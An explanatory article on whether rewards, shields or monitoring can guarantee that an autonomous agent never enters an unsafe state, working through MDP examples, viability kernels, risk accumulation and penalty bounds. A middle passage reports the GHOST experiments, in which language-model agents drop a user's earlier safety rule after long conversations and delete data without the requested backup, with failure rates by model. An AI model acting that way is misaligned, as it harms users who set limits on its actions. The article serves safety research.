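# Can rewards or oversight guarantee that an agent never enters an unsafe state?

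## The question, the model and the kinds of guarantee

An autonomous agent is a system that takes many actions in an environment without a person choosing each one. Examples include a delivery robot and a language model that runs commands on a company's computers. Most of these environments contain states that the agent must never enter, such as a collision or an erased database. Researchers call these *unsafe states* or, depending on the field, failure states, bad states or inadmissible states.

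Designers have three broad ways to keep an agent out of unsafe states. They can choose the reward that the agent learns to maximise, place a component called a shield between the agent and the world to block some of its actions, or watch the agent and judge it from outside. Researchers have proved theorems about each approach. Some show that a guarantee is possible and others that it is not, but these results conflict less than their wording suggests because they rest on different assumptions.

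Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, gives one of the bluntest negative answers. Basir argues that if an unsafe state is reachable at all, neither the agent's objective nor governance that reacts afterwards can guarantee that the system avoids it under sustained operation. Whether that is right depends on what "reachable" means, which we need a model to define precisely.

### One server, two actions

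The usual model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent also receives a reward at each step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen so far, and it may involve chance.

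In a simple example, an agent keeps a server running, and the server is either Working or Failed. In Working, the agent has two actions. The careful action earns a reward of 1 and leaves the server in Working, while the fast action earns a reward of 2 but moves the server to Failed with probability $p$. Failed is unsafe and permanent, and the agent earns a reward of 0 from then on.

Rewards further off count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.99, the agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $0.99^t$, so a reward 500 steps ahead keeps less than 1% of its face value. The careful action forever is then worth $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. The fast action forever has a value $V$ that satisfies $V = 2 + 0.99(1-p)V$, which gives

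$$V = \frac{2}{0.01 + 0.99p}.$$

At $p = 0.02$ this is about 67, and careful wins. At $p = 0.01$ it is about 100.5, so an agent that maximises this reward perfectly takes the fast action at every step and eventually destroys the server. The break-even point is $p = 1/99$. (A large enough penalty for failing would reverse the choice.)

Researchers have reduced real agents to finite models like this two-state one. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (2026) replaces the whole transcript of a tool-using language model with a short list of yes/no facts, such as whether the agent holds write access or has already made an irreversible call. Each combination of answers is a state, so the number of states is finite. The reduction requires that the listed facts capture whatever matters for safety in the next step, that harm is permanent, that stopping is always possible, and that the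 environment does not adapt to which agent it faces.

Basir distrusts MDPs for this purpose because a memoryless state doesn't record how harm builds up through repetition, but accepts that a designer can add memory to the state. For a server that wears out gradually, a counter of past fast actions would be enough.

### Reachable is not the same as unavoidable

An unsafe state is *reachable* if at least one sequence of the agent's available actions leads to it with positive probability. If $p = 0$, no action leads to Failed, so there is nothing to prevent. If $p > 0$, Failed is reachable, but the agent can avoid it forever by taking the careful action.

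If we add a starting state, Booting, from which every action leads to Failed with probability 0.3 and to Working otherwise, no policy is guaranteed to avoid Failed. Rewards, shields and monitors can't provide that guarantee either, because they all work by changing which actions the agent takes. An emergency stop counts as one more action. So an absolute guarantee is only worth asking about when the agent can reach unsafe states but can also avoid them with certainty.

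The proof sketch for Basir's theorem relies on exploration. It assumes that as long as a path to the unsafe state exists, an agent acting under uncertainty or on an imperfect objective gives that path some non-zero probability over unbounded time. This is reasonable for an agent that keeps experimenting, but it can be false for a fixed policy, such as the one that always takes the careful action and so gives the path zero probability. The theorem holds if "reachable" means reachable under the policy that is actually running, but then it is no longer an argument against relying on rewards, since a well-chosen reward may be what made the policy careful. Basir also claims that an agent in sustained operation will *eventually* find the path, which is a stronger claim and depends on how small risks add up.

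When no policy is certain to be safe, the designer has to decide what to optimise instead. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, consider this choice for dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. If a dead end has a finite cost, the designer can minimise the average total cost. For example, someone who might miss a concert because of a missed flight connection can count the price of the ticket as the cost. Climbers on Everest treat death as infinitely costly, and since every route has some risk of death, every route has infinite expected cost and the routes cannot be ranked by their average cost. In such cases, Kolobov and colleagues first minimise the probability of reaching a dead end, then compare costs only among the policies that tie on that probability.

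### The viability kernel

An agent that waits until the last step to avoid an unsafe state may have no safe action left. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) describes a toy spaceship with five states. State 5 is a crash, and every action in state 4 leads to a crash. From states 1, 2 and 3 the ship can stay safe forever, although from 3 it can never get back to 1 or 2.

The set {1, 2, 3} is the *viability kernel*, the states from which some policy can avoid the unsafe states forever. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition for worlds without chance, where any run that leaves the kernel fails within finite time. For random transitions, *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) defines the kernel as the states where the lowest attainable probability of a violation is zero. In this case a run that leaves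 the kernel may never fail. Booting lies outside the kernel, yet 70% of servers that start there never fail if the agent is careful afterwards.

Computing the kernel takes a simple elimination. Start with $K_0$, all states that are not themselves unsafe. Then repeatedly throw out every state that has no action leading back into the current set with probability 1:

$$K_{k+1} = \{s \in K_k : \text{some action } a \text{ has } P(K_k \mid s,a) = 1\}.$$

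After $k$ rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay safe for the next $k$ steps with probability 1. For the spaceship, the first round removes state 4 and the second removes nothing, so the procedure stops. It always stops when there are finitely many states, because each round before the last removes at least one.

In infinite models, the elimination can keep a state that it should remove. For example, a state might have an action $n$ for every whole number $n$, where action $n$ keeps the agent safe for exactly $n$ steps. The agent can then stay safe for any finite time but not forever, so the elimination never removes the state. Wang and Zhang rule out such cases by requiring a closed safe set, a compact set of actions (closed and bounded, in their setting) and transition probabilities that vary continuously. The actions that are good enough for $k$ steps then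 form nested compact sets, which must share a member, and that action is good enough for every horizon.

Some actions available in the kernel do not preserve viability, so Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, also track the state-action pairs that do. When the server is in Working, only the careful action preserves viability, and a shield that allows nothing else keeps the server safe whatever the agent prefers.

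### Five guarantees, from strong to weak

"The agent is safe" can mean quite different things, and a theorem about one meaning need not carry over to another.

| Guarantee | What it requires of the policy |
|---|---|
| Sure | No run that the policy can produce contains an unsafe state |
| Almost-sure | The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is 0 |
| Bounded risk | That probability is at most a set number δ, usually over a finite horizon |
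| Minimal risk | No other policy has a lower probability |
| Expected cost | The cost of violations, averaged over runs, stays below a budget |

The top two guarantees are equivalent for the server, and for any finite MDP. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) records this as a known fact about safety. A run that violates safety does so at some particular step, and in a finite model the part of the run up to that step has positive probability. So if a violation is possible, its probability is above zero. In a continuous model, the two guarantees can differ. If the server's load is a random real number between 0 and 1, and the server fails only at a load of exactly 0.5, failure is possible but has probability zero.

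Another grade of guarantee in the theoretical literature, *limit-sure*, requires policies whose success probability comes arbitrarily close to 1, though no single policy need reach 1. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*, give an example with two robots at a guarded door. The robots break if both cross at once, the guard can scan only one of them, and they cannot coordinate their random choices. If each crosses with a small probability $\epsilon$ per round, they get through with probability $1-\epsilon$, but never with certainty. The robots' goal is to reach something. When the goal is to stay safe, Brice and colleagues prove that if risk can come arbitrarily close to zero in a finite model, some policy brings it to exactly zero, even for such teams playing against an opponent.

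A bounded-risk guarantee is weaker than an almost-sure one. If $p = 0.01$ and the agent takes the fast action once and the careful one ever after, its lifetime probability of failure is 0.01, which satisfies a bound of 1% but violates the almost-sure guarantee. The viability kernel also has a bounded-risk version. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a state as viable if some policy stays safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ over a finite horizon, which would readmit Booting for any $\delta$ of 0.3 or more.

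A minimal-risk guarantee means that no other policy has a lower risk of entering an unsafe state, but how large that risk is depends on the world the agent is in. From Booting, careful behaviour attains the lowest possible risk, which is 30%. From Working, the lowest possible risk is zero, so the minimal-risk guarantee is equivalent to the almost-sure one.

A limit on expected cost is the weakest kind of guarantee and one of the most popular. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint and attributes this one's popularity to its form. A sum of costs has the same form as a sum of rewards, so the same algorithms can handle both. But an agent can have a low expected cost and still be certain to fail. Suppose each step in Failed costs 1, discounted at 0.99 like the rewards, and an agent is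 careful for 1,000 steps and fast forever after. It is certain to destroy the server, but its expected cost is at most $100 \times 0.99^{1000}$, about 0.004, which is within a budget of 0.01.

The spread between runs is a problem even without discounting. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a small MDP in which one action earns a unit of reward and causes a unit of damage, and the other ends the damage. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, the optimal policy picks the damaging action with probability 5/6 each time. About one run in six has no damage, and about one in six has 10 units or more. If the limit must hold with probability 1, the optimal policy takes the damaging action exactly five times and then stops.

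Still, a limit on expected cost can sometimes imply a stronger guarantee. Wachi and colleagues show that the expected *number* of visits to unsafe states, without discounting, is never smaller than the probability of at least one visit. Limiting expected visits therefore also limits risk, though the limit is often stricter than necessary. For example, a single fast action at the start of 1,000 steps, with $p = 0.01$, gives about 10 expected steps in Failed but a risk of only 1%. Counting only the entry into Failed makes the two numbers equal, since the server can fail only once. A limit of exactly zero on expected cost, which Wang and Zhang impose, gives the almost-sure guarantee even with discounting, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if violations have probability zero. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement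 Learning* that a suitable cost can imply a bound on the probability of violation, but that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent in general.

### Four assumptions to keep track of

Which of these guarantees a theorem can prove depends mostly on four things. One is *reachability*, meaning which unsafe states the agent can enter from where it starts, and with which actions. A server with its fast action removed is a different system from one whose agent can use that action but prefers not to, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

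The *horizon* matters as much. Suppose the server's disk fills up after 30 steps even if the agent is careful, the server then fails, and no action clears the disk. The agent can perfectly guarantee safety for 29 steps, even though it was outside the viability kernel from the start. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, define safety as staying in safe states up to a fixed step $K$, and train policies to push $K$ as far out as their guarantee allows. Such a guarantee does not establish whether the agent can stay safe after step $K$.

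So far the agent has always known which state it is in. Without this *observability*, it may be unable to stay safe even if every state has a safe action. For example, the model could include a state Worn that looks exactly like Working, where a restart is the only safe action in Worn but destroys a server in Working. An agent that knew the state would never fail, but an agent that can't tell the two apart has no action that is safe in both.

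The last assumption is *knowledge* of the environment and of the unsafe set. How much knowledge is necessary depends on the guarantee. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that almost-sure safety in a finite MDP depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities, so the designer of the server agent needs to know only whether $p$ is zero. A bound on risk requires at least an upper limit on $p$. Trials alone cannot show that $p$ is zero. If $p$ were 0.001, a thousand fast actions would still produce no failure 37% of the time. Ma and colleagues accordingly treat perfect safety as impractical when the dynamics are unknown, and aim for a high probability of safety instead. The need to know the unsafe set is perhaps easier to overlook. If the designer's list of unsafe states leaves out some harm, a policy can satisfy the strongest guarantee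 in the table and still cause that harm.

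## How small risks add up over long operation

Basir's claim that an agent in sustained operation will *eventually* reach an unsafe state depends on how small risks combine. Let $r_t$ be the *per-step risk* at step $t$, which is the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at that step, given that it has entered none before. To get through $n$ steps, the agent has to survive the first, then the second given that it survived the first, and so on. Its chance of surviving them all is therefore

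$$(1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_n).$$

(Some methods for learning from a mentor, a trusted supervisor whom the agent can ask what to do, maximise a product of this kind.)

If the per-step risk never falls below some $\epsilon > 0$, every factor is at most $1-\epsilon$. The probability of a violation within $n$ steps is then at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$, which tends to 1 as $n$ grows. With $p = 0.001$, the server agent has a $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$ chance of getting through a thousand fast actions and a 63% chance of destroying the server. A risk of one in a million over a million steps also gives 63%, because $(1-1/n)^n$ is close to 0.37 for every large $n$. To keep the total risk under 1% over a million steps, a constant per-step risk must be at most about one in a hundred million.

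### Dependence between steps

The steps of a real agent are rarely independent. For example, a language model that has just respected a rule may be more likely to respect it again. But if the risk at each step stays above some fixed positive level, whatever safe steps came before, the probability that the agent has entered an unsafe state still approaches 1 as it keeps running.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove this in a slightly more general form. Suppose that on occasion $k$, whatever has happened so far, an agent that is still safe has at least an $\epsilon_k$ chance of a violation. Let $A_k$ be the event that the first $k$ occasions pass safely. After each safe history the agent survives the next occasion with probability at most $1-\epsilon_k$, so the same limit holds on average over all safe histories:

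$$P(A_k) \le (1-\epsilon_k)\,P(A_{k-1}).$$

Applying this $n$ times and using $1-x \le e^{-x}$ gives

$$P(A_n) \le e^{-(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2+\dots+\epsilon_n)}.$$

If the sum in the exponent grows without limit, the chance of surviving forever is zero. The proof never assumes independence.

However, the risk per action may have no floor if the outcomes of successive actions depend on each other. Suppose half of all servers have a sturdy disk that the fast action never harms. In the other half, each fast action destroys the server with probability 1%, and nobody can tell which servers are which. The first fast action then has a risk of 0.5%. If the risk never fell below that, every server would eventually fail, but half never do. Each fast action that a server survives is evidence that its disk is sturdy, and after 1,000 of them the risk of the next is below one in two million. The risk falls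 because most of the fragile servers have already been destroyed, although no individual server has become safer.

### Occasions, steps and deployment windows

A step with no risk contributes a factor of 1 to the product, so $n$ should count only the hazardous occasions. With $p = 0.001$, an agent that takes the fast action ten times in a million steps has a total risk of 1%, while one that takes it at every step for only 5,000 steps has a risk of over 99%. Shen and colleagues count "safety-critical opportunities" rather than turns of dialogue, since an agent can chat for a hundred turns without any chance to delete a file.

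*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) limits a vehicle planner's probability of collision over $T$ steps to $\rho_0 + \delta T$, where $\rho_0$ is a fixed allowance and $\delta$ is the amount added per step. If $\delta$ is positive, the limit eventually exceeds 1 and then allows any probability of collision. If $\delta$ is zero, the limit is a risk budget for the whole task, which a shield could allocate one action at a time.

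In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that developers show why the probability of catastrophe should stay below a threshold, such as 0.1%, during a stated deployment window, and reassess if the window is extended. Even with reassessment, risk accumulates across windows. If each window lasted a week and carried the full 0.1% risk, the cumulative risk would reach 50% after about 13 years.

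### Risks with a finite sum

As long as no single $r_t$ equals 1, the agent has a nonzero chance of never entering an unsafe state exactly when the sum of the per-step risks, $r_1 + r_2 + \dots$, is finite. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most that sum. For example, if $r_t = \epsilon/2^t$, the sum is $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the per-step risks are 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, and the total risk stays below 1% however long the agent runs.

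An agent can be certain to fail eventually even if its risk falls at every step. If $r_t = 1/(t+1)$, the chance of surviving $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$, which tends to zero. If $r_t = 1/(t+1)^2$, the chance of survival tends to one half. Failure is not certain when the risks have a finite sum, but a designer who wants safety also needs that sum to be small.

If an agent's risk must halve at every step, it must be about a million times lower after 20 more steps, so even a constant one-in-a-billion chance of a hardware fault at each step would eventually exceed the limit. The agent must also get better at handling the hazard each time or meet it less often. The server agent can meet it less often by taking the fast action at step $t$ with probability $1/2^t$ and otherwise being careful, which makes its risk at that step exactly $p/2^t$. But then it takes the fast action only once on average, however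 long it runs. As long as $p$ is fixed, a finite total risk means a finite expected number of fast actions, so the agent more or less has to give the action up. To keep using it forever, the agent would have to distinguish harmless uses from harmful ones with ever greater accuracy.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks how far that is possible for a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters. A gate accepts or rejects each change. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$th change if it is unsafe, and $\tau_n$ the probability that it accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens wants the $\delta_n$ to have a finite sum, to limit risk, and the $\tau_n$ an infinite one, so that improvement never dries up. Suppose the gate is a classifier, and safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features that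 it uses. Then Hölder's inequality gives

$$\tau_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad \beta < 1.$$

If $\delta_n$ falls like $1/n^q$ for some $q > 1$, and the two kinds of change overlap enough, one can choose $\beta$ so that $q\beta > 1$. The $\tau_n$ then have a finite sum too, and improvement eventually stops.

This theorem does not cover slower schedules, such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, but they still let few safe changes through in practice. Scrivens calculates that over a million proposals, with the $\delta_n$ adding up to 1, the best classifier accepts about 87 safe changes, while a gate that requires proof of safety accepts about 500,000. Such a gate has $\delta_n = 0$ by construction. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, a gate of this type accepted 35% of safe changes, though its proofs relied on estimated constants.

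### Somewhere with no risk at all

In a finite model, an agent whose policy depends only on the current state cannot reduce its risk indefinitely on a schedule like $\epsilon/2^t$, because its risk in a given state is always the same. It can survive forever only by reaching a region where the risk is zero.

*Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) proves a version of this for continuous models, assuming the safe set is compact and transition probabilities vary continuously. The chance of staying safe forever is zero from every state if and only if the safe set has no non-empty *absorbing* subset, one the process never leaves after entering. If there is no such subset, then for some number of steps $m$ and some $\rho < 1$, the process has at most a $\rho$ chance of staying safe for $m$ steps, wherever it starts. Its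 chance of staying safe for $n$ steps is then at most $\rho^{\lfloor n/m \rfloor}$, even if many individual steps carry no risk.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) gives a short proof that if a process has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some state, then there is a state from which it stays safe with certainty. Let $V(x)$ be the probability of staying safe forever from state $x$. Compactness and continuity ensure that $V$ reaches a maximum, which must be positive. At a state where $V$ is largest, it equals the average of its values at the possible next states, with unsafe states counting as zero. That average can equal the maximum only if practically every value in it does. So the process moves only to states where $V is also at its maximum, and these are all safe because the maximum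 is positive.

Wu and colleagues turn this into a method that computes a zero-risk region, then uses samples of the random disturbances to certify the states from which the system is likely to reach it. In one of their nine examples, the area with at least an 80% chance of permanent safety is over four times as large as the zero-risk region.

For an agent that chooses its actions, the viability kernel plays this role, but it has to be exactly free of risk. Tkachev and Abate take a process that can stay safe forever with certainty and add, at each step, a tiny probability $\delta$ of a jump that may land outside the safe set. However small $\delta$ is, the chance of staying safe forever drops from 1 to 0. Over a finite period, the risk can still be small. If the careful action destroyed the server once in a billion steps, and the agent took one step per second, the risk would be about 3% in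 the first year.

### What the GHOST experiments measured

Whether real agents have a floor on their risk is an empirical question. Shen and colleagues use the name GHOST for a failure in which an agent breaks a safety rule that the user stated many turns earlier, although nobody has attacked the agent or withdrawn the rule.

Shen and colleagues' test has 103 cases involving files, email, finance, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. In one case, the user asks the agent to delete a data file but to back it up first. The conversation then drifts to harmless topics, such as the literature of Kyoto and Bauhaus architecture, for about 6,000 tokens and 56 to 160 messages, depending on the case. The user then asks the agent to resume the task, either repeating the rule about the backup or leaving it out. Matched versions use a short history. The researchers ran each version five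 times per model. They counted a GHOST event when, after the long chat, a model completed the task safely if the user repeated the rule but unsafely if the user left it out.

| Model | Unsafe: short history, rule not repeated | Unsafe: long history, rule repeated | Unsafe: long history, rule not repeated | GHOST events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% | 8.7% |
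| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 8.5% |

These results are good evidence that risk rises between the two tested lengths when the agent has to recall the rule itself. They are weak evidence for a constant floor on risk, because each case contains only one sensitive action. The experiment therefore measures the risk the first time an agent faces such an action, not the risk after it has handled fifty safely.

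The average also doesn't show differences between cases. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 12.4% chance of failing each time, its chance of failing at least once in 20 occasions would be 93%. If it always failed on about 13 of the 103 cases and never on the others, repeating one randomly chosen case 20 times would leave that chance at about 13%. The actual risk seems to be somewhere in between. The 95% confidence interval for its GHOST rate, which allows for differences between cases, runs from 6.4% to 17.1%. That is about twice as wide as it would be if the 515 pairs of runs were independent, so the failures probably cluster in particular cases. An agent that met a new random case each time would face the average risk each time, as long as the mix of cases and its behaviour stayed the same.

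Research on ordinary task failure has the same problem. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. He later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate probably falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length often cannot reveal whether the rate is constant, falling or rising. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a falling rate, and so can tasks whose failure rate rises.

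Step-by-step records are more informative. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and estimates the chance at each step that an agent takes an action that ends the episode, given that it has not already done so. A similar study of safety rules would have to put the same agent in many hazardous situations during one run.

Shen and colleagues also tested a defence that stores the user's rules, restores them when a task resumes and checks actions before they run. With it, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs. But even if the runs were independent, an agent with a 0.5% risk per run would have about an 8% chance of getting the same result. Over 1,000 independent runs, its chance of at least one unsafe completion would be more than 99%.

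### Does any non-zero risk make catastrophe certain?

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. They sort the states of a language-model agent into five risk levels, from Safe to Violated, and estimate the probabilities of moving between them from recorded runs. In the resulting model, every path ends in Violated with probability 1.

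The paper attributes the eventual certainty of a violation to the way its model records risk, since an agent that has read a password cannot un-read it. That alone doesn't make a violation certain, because an agent could read the password without ever doing anything dangerous with it. The conclusion also requires that the transition probabilities never change and that Violated is the only level an agent can never leave. The model has no state for a finished task, and adding one that the agent could reach before a violation would bring the probability of a violation below 1. In the recorded runs, which lasted at most 25 steps, all 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, but only 4% of system administration runs and 3% of debugging runs did.

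A non-zero risk on each hazardous occasion doesn't always make catastrophe certain. It does if the occasions never stop and, however the agent has stayed safe so far, the risk on each one stays above the corresponding term of a series with an infinite sum. Even then, catastrophe may take a long time to happen. A risk can also be unacceptable without making catastrophe certain. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI can become safer but never 100% safe, and that this is not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. That is a judgement about how much total risk to accept, and it doesn't require catastrophe to be certain.

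In a finite model, Basir's exploring agent will almost surely reach the unsafe state if it tries random actions at a fixed rate forever and every safe state has some sequence of actions that could lead to the unsafe one. But if its chances of trying a dangerous action add up to a small enough total over all steps, it will probably never try one.

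## When a penalty makes every optimal policy safe

A designer can try to put an agent off a dangerous action by charging it for failure. Suppose the server agent pays a one-off cost $C$ at the step in which the server fails. Taking the fast action forever is then worth $(2-pC)/(0.01+0.99p)$, while taking the careful action forever is still worth 100. The careful action is the only optimal one when

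$$C > \frac{1}{p} - 99.$$

The penalty $C$ must exceed 1 when $p = 0.01$, 901 when $p = 0.001$, and 999,901 when $p$ is one in a million. Some finite penalty is always enough, but its size depends on $p$, so no fixed penalty works in every environment. If the designer estimates $p$ at 0.001 and sets $C = 1{,}000$, but $p$ is really 0.0005, the optimal agent takes the fast action at every step and destroys the server after 2,000 steps on average. A designer who relies on a penalty therefore needs to know a positive lower bound on $p$, not just that $p$ might not be zero.

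A sufficient penalty exists in every finite MDP for an agent that starts inside the viability kernel. Consider the policies that always choose the same action in the same state. There are finitely many of them, so among those that risk failure from somewhere in the kernel, one has the smallest discounted probability of failure, $\eta > 0$. (A failure $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.) With rewards between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, a policy that risks failure is worth at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma) - \eta C$, and a safe one at least $R_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe policy is therefore better whenever

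$$C > \frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta}.$$

Optimal policies that choose at random are also safe, because they can only mix actions that are themselves optimal. For the server with $p = 0.001$, the formula gives about 2,200, which is sufficient but more than the necessary 901. The penalty has to be large when $\eta$ is small, which happens when failure is unlikely or far in the future.

### Worlds without chance

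In a deterministic world, each action has a certain outcome, so only delay can weaken a penalty. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty then makes every optimal policy safe when starting from any state in the viability kernel. They assume that an agent outside the kernel fails within $T$ steps, whatever it does.

The proof compares the two sides of the kernel's boundary. A policy that stays inside never pays the penalty, so raising the penalty doesn't change what staying is worth. Outside, every policy pays within $T$ steps, so if $R$ is the highest reward available there, the best attainable value is at most

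$$R\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T}) - \gamma^{T} C.$$

This falls without limit as $C$ grows. Once $C is large enough, even the most rewarding way of leaving the kernel is worth less than the least rewarding way of staying in it, so leaving is never optimal. The optimal policies are then the best of the safe policies, so in theory the designer loses nothing by setting the penalty higher than necessary.

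The threshold grows with $1/\gamma^{T}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that factor is about 1.1 for a failure 10 steps away and over 23,000 for one 1,000 steps away. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses one unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it instead gains one unit per second until it hits the floor and breaks. Suppose crossing the shelf takes five seconds and a reward one second away keeps 37% of its value. Their formula then gives a threshold of about 4.4 for a one-second fall and 295 for a five-second fall. They advise applying the penalty as soon as failure becomes unavoidable. In this example, a penalty of 2 for crossing the edge would be enough, however long the fall.

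The penalty needed also depends on the ordinary task reward. In a second example, a simulated satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns a reward only for settling at the target height, any positive penalty makes the optimal policies safe. If it earns 1 for being near that height at any speed, it can also collect this reward on a path that ends in a crash, and the penalty must be 111. If the reward instead includes deductions for speed and thrust, staying safe lowers the satellite's task reward, and the penalty must be 136.

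### Failure within a known number of steps

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives a rule for setting the penalty without knowing the viability kernel. The rule uses the highest and lowest rewards, $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$, and a number $H$ such that an agent that can no longer avoid failure fails within $H$ steps. For a car approaching a pedestrian, $H$ is roughly the time it takes to brake to a halt.

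Their agent pays a cost $c$ at every step from the failure onwards, where the server agent paid only once. An unsafe action leads at best to $H$ steps at the highest reward and then to $-c$ forever. A safe action leads at worst to the lowest reward forever. Comparing the two discounted sums gives

$$c > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty per step must exceed about 0.11 if $H = 10$ and about 151 if $H = 500$.

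The rule also works with an imperfect model of the world, if the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent then values each action by the worst state in the set. If any action is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest value is certain to be safe. But in unfamiliar situations the sets have to be large, and there may be no action that meets this threshold, so the theorem doesn't guarantee safety there.

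Thomas and colleagues also sketch an extension to random worlds. They call an action unacceptable if the agent, however well it behaves afterwards, fails with probability at least $\delta$. They assume that after such an action failure comes within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, where $q$ cannot exceed $\delta$. Their argument then requires

$$c\,(q\gamma^{H}-\delta) > r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^{H}) - (1-\delta)\,r_{\min}.$$

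The bracket on the left is negative. If $r_{\max}$ is zero or more, the right-hand side is at least zero, so no positive penalty satisfies the condition. A tighter estimate alone would not remove the difficulty, because an acceptable action may have a risk just below $\delta$ and an unacceptable one a risk of exactly $\delta$, and a larger penalty lowers the value of both by almost the same amount. To choose a penalty that separates two actions, the designer needs to know how much their risks differ.

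### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) use such a gap to handle random worlds. They look for the *Minmax penalty*, the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task's other rewards. By "safe" they mean only that no other policy has a lower risk (the minimal-risk guarantee).

They bound the penalty using two properties of the environment, its diameter and its controllability. Suppose every run ends in either a safe goal or an unsafe state. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to reach one of these end states. The controllability, written $\kappa$ here because $C$ is already the penalty, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For the proof, we can take it to be the smallest non-zero difference in failure probability between two policies starting from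 the same state, counting only policies that fix one action for each state.

If the rewards lie between $R_{\min} \le 0$ and $R_{\max} \ge 0$, the total task reward of any policy lies between $R_{\min}D$ and $R_{\max}D$. So a riskier policy can gain at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$ over the safest one. It also pays the penalty more often, by a probability of at least $\kappa$. The risk is therefore never worth taking if

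$$C > (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}.$$

Expressed as a reward for entering an unsafe state, this is anything below $(R_{\min}-R_{\max})D/\kappa$.

$\kappa$ has to be the smallest non-zero difference. If it were the smallest difference between *any* two distinct policies, it would be zero whenever two of them were equally safe, for example when a robot can pass a pillar on either side. The formula would then require an infinite penalty, although a finite one is enough.

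To illustrate the bound, suppose a robot can take two routes to its goal. The short route takes one step and has a 10% chance of ending in a pit. The long route takes three steps and has a 2% chance of ending in the pit, at the last step. Each step before the last has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 0, and ending in the pit has a reward of $-C$. The expected total reward is $-0.1C$ for the short route and $-2-0.02C$ for the long one, so the long route is better when $C$ exceeds 25. With $D = 3$ and $\kappa = 0.08$, the bound is $3/0.08 = 37.5$, which is sufficient but higher than necessary. Raising the penalty further cannot reduce the risk below 2%, because no available policy has a lower risk.

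Nangue Tasse and colleagues compare penalties on a small chain of this type, called a chain-walk. A penalty that is too small can make the optimal policy fail more often than it has to, while one that is too large may slow learning. They also prove that computing the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. An agent can learn $D$ and $\kappa$ by evaluating policies, but these give only a bound on the penalty, not its exact value.

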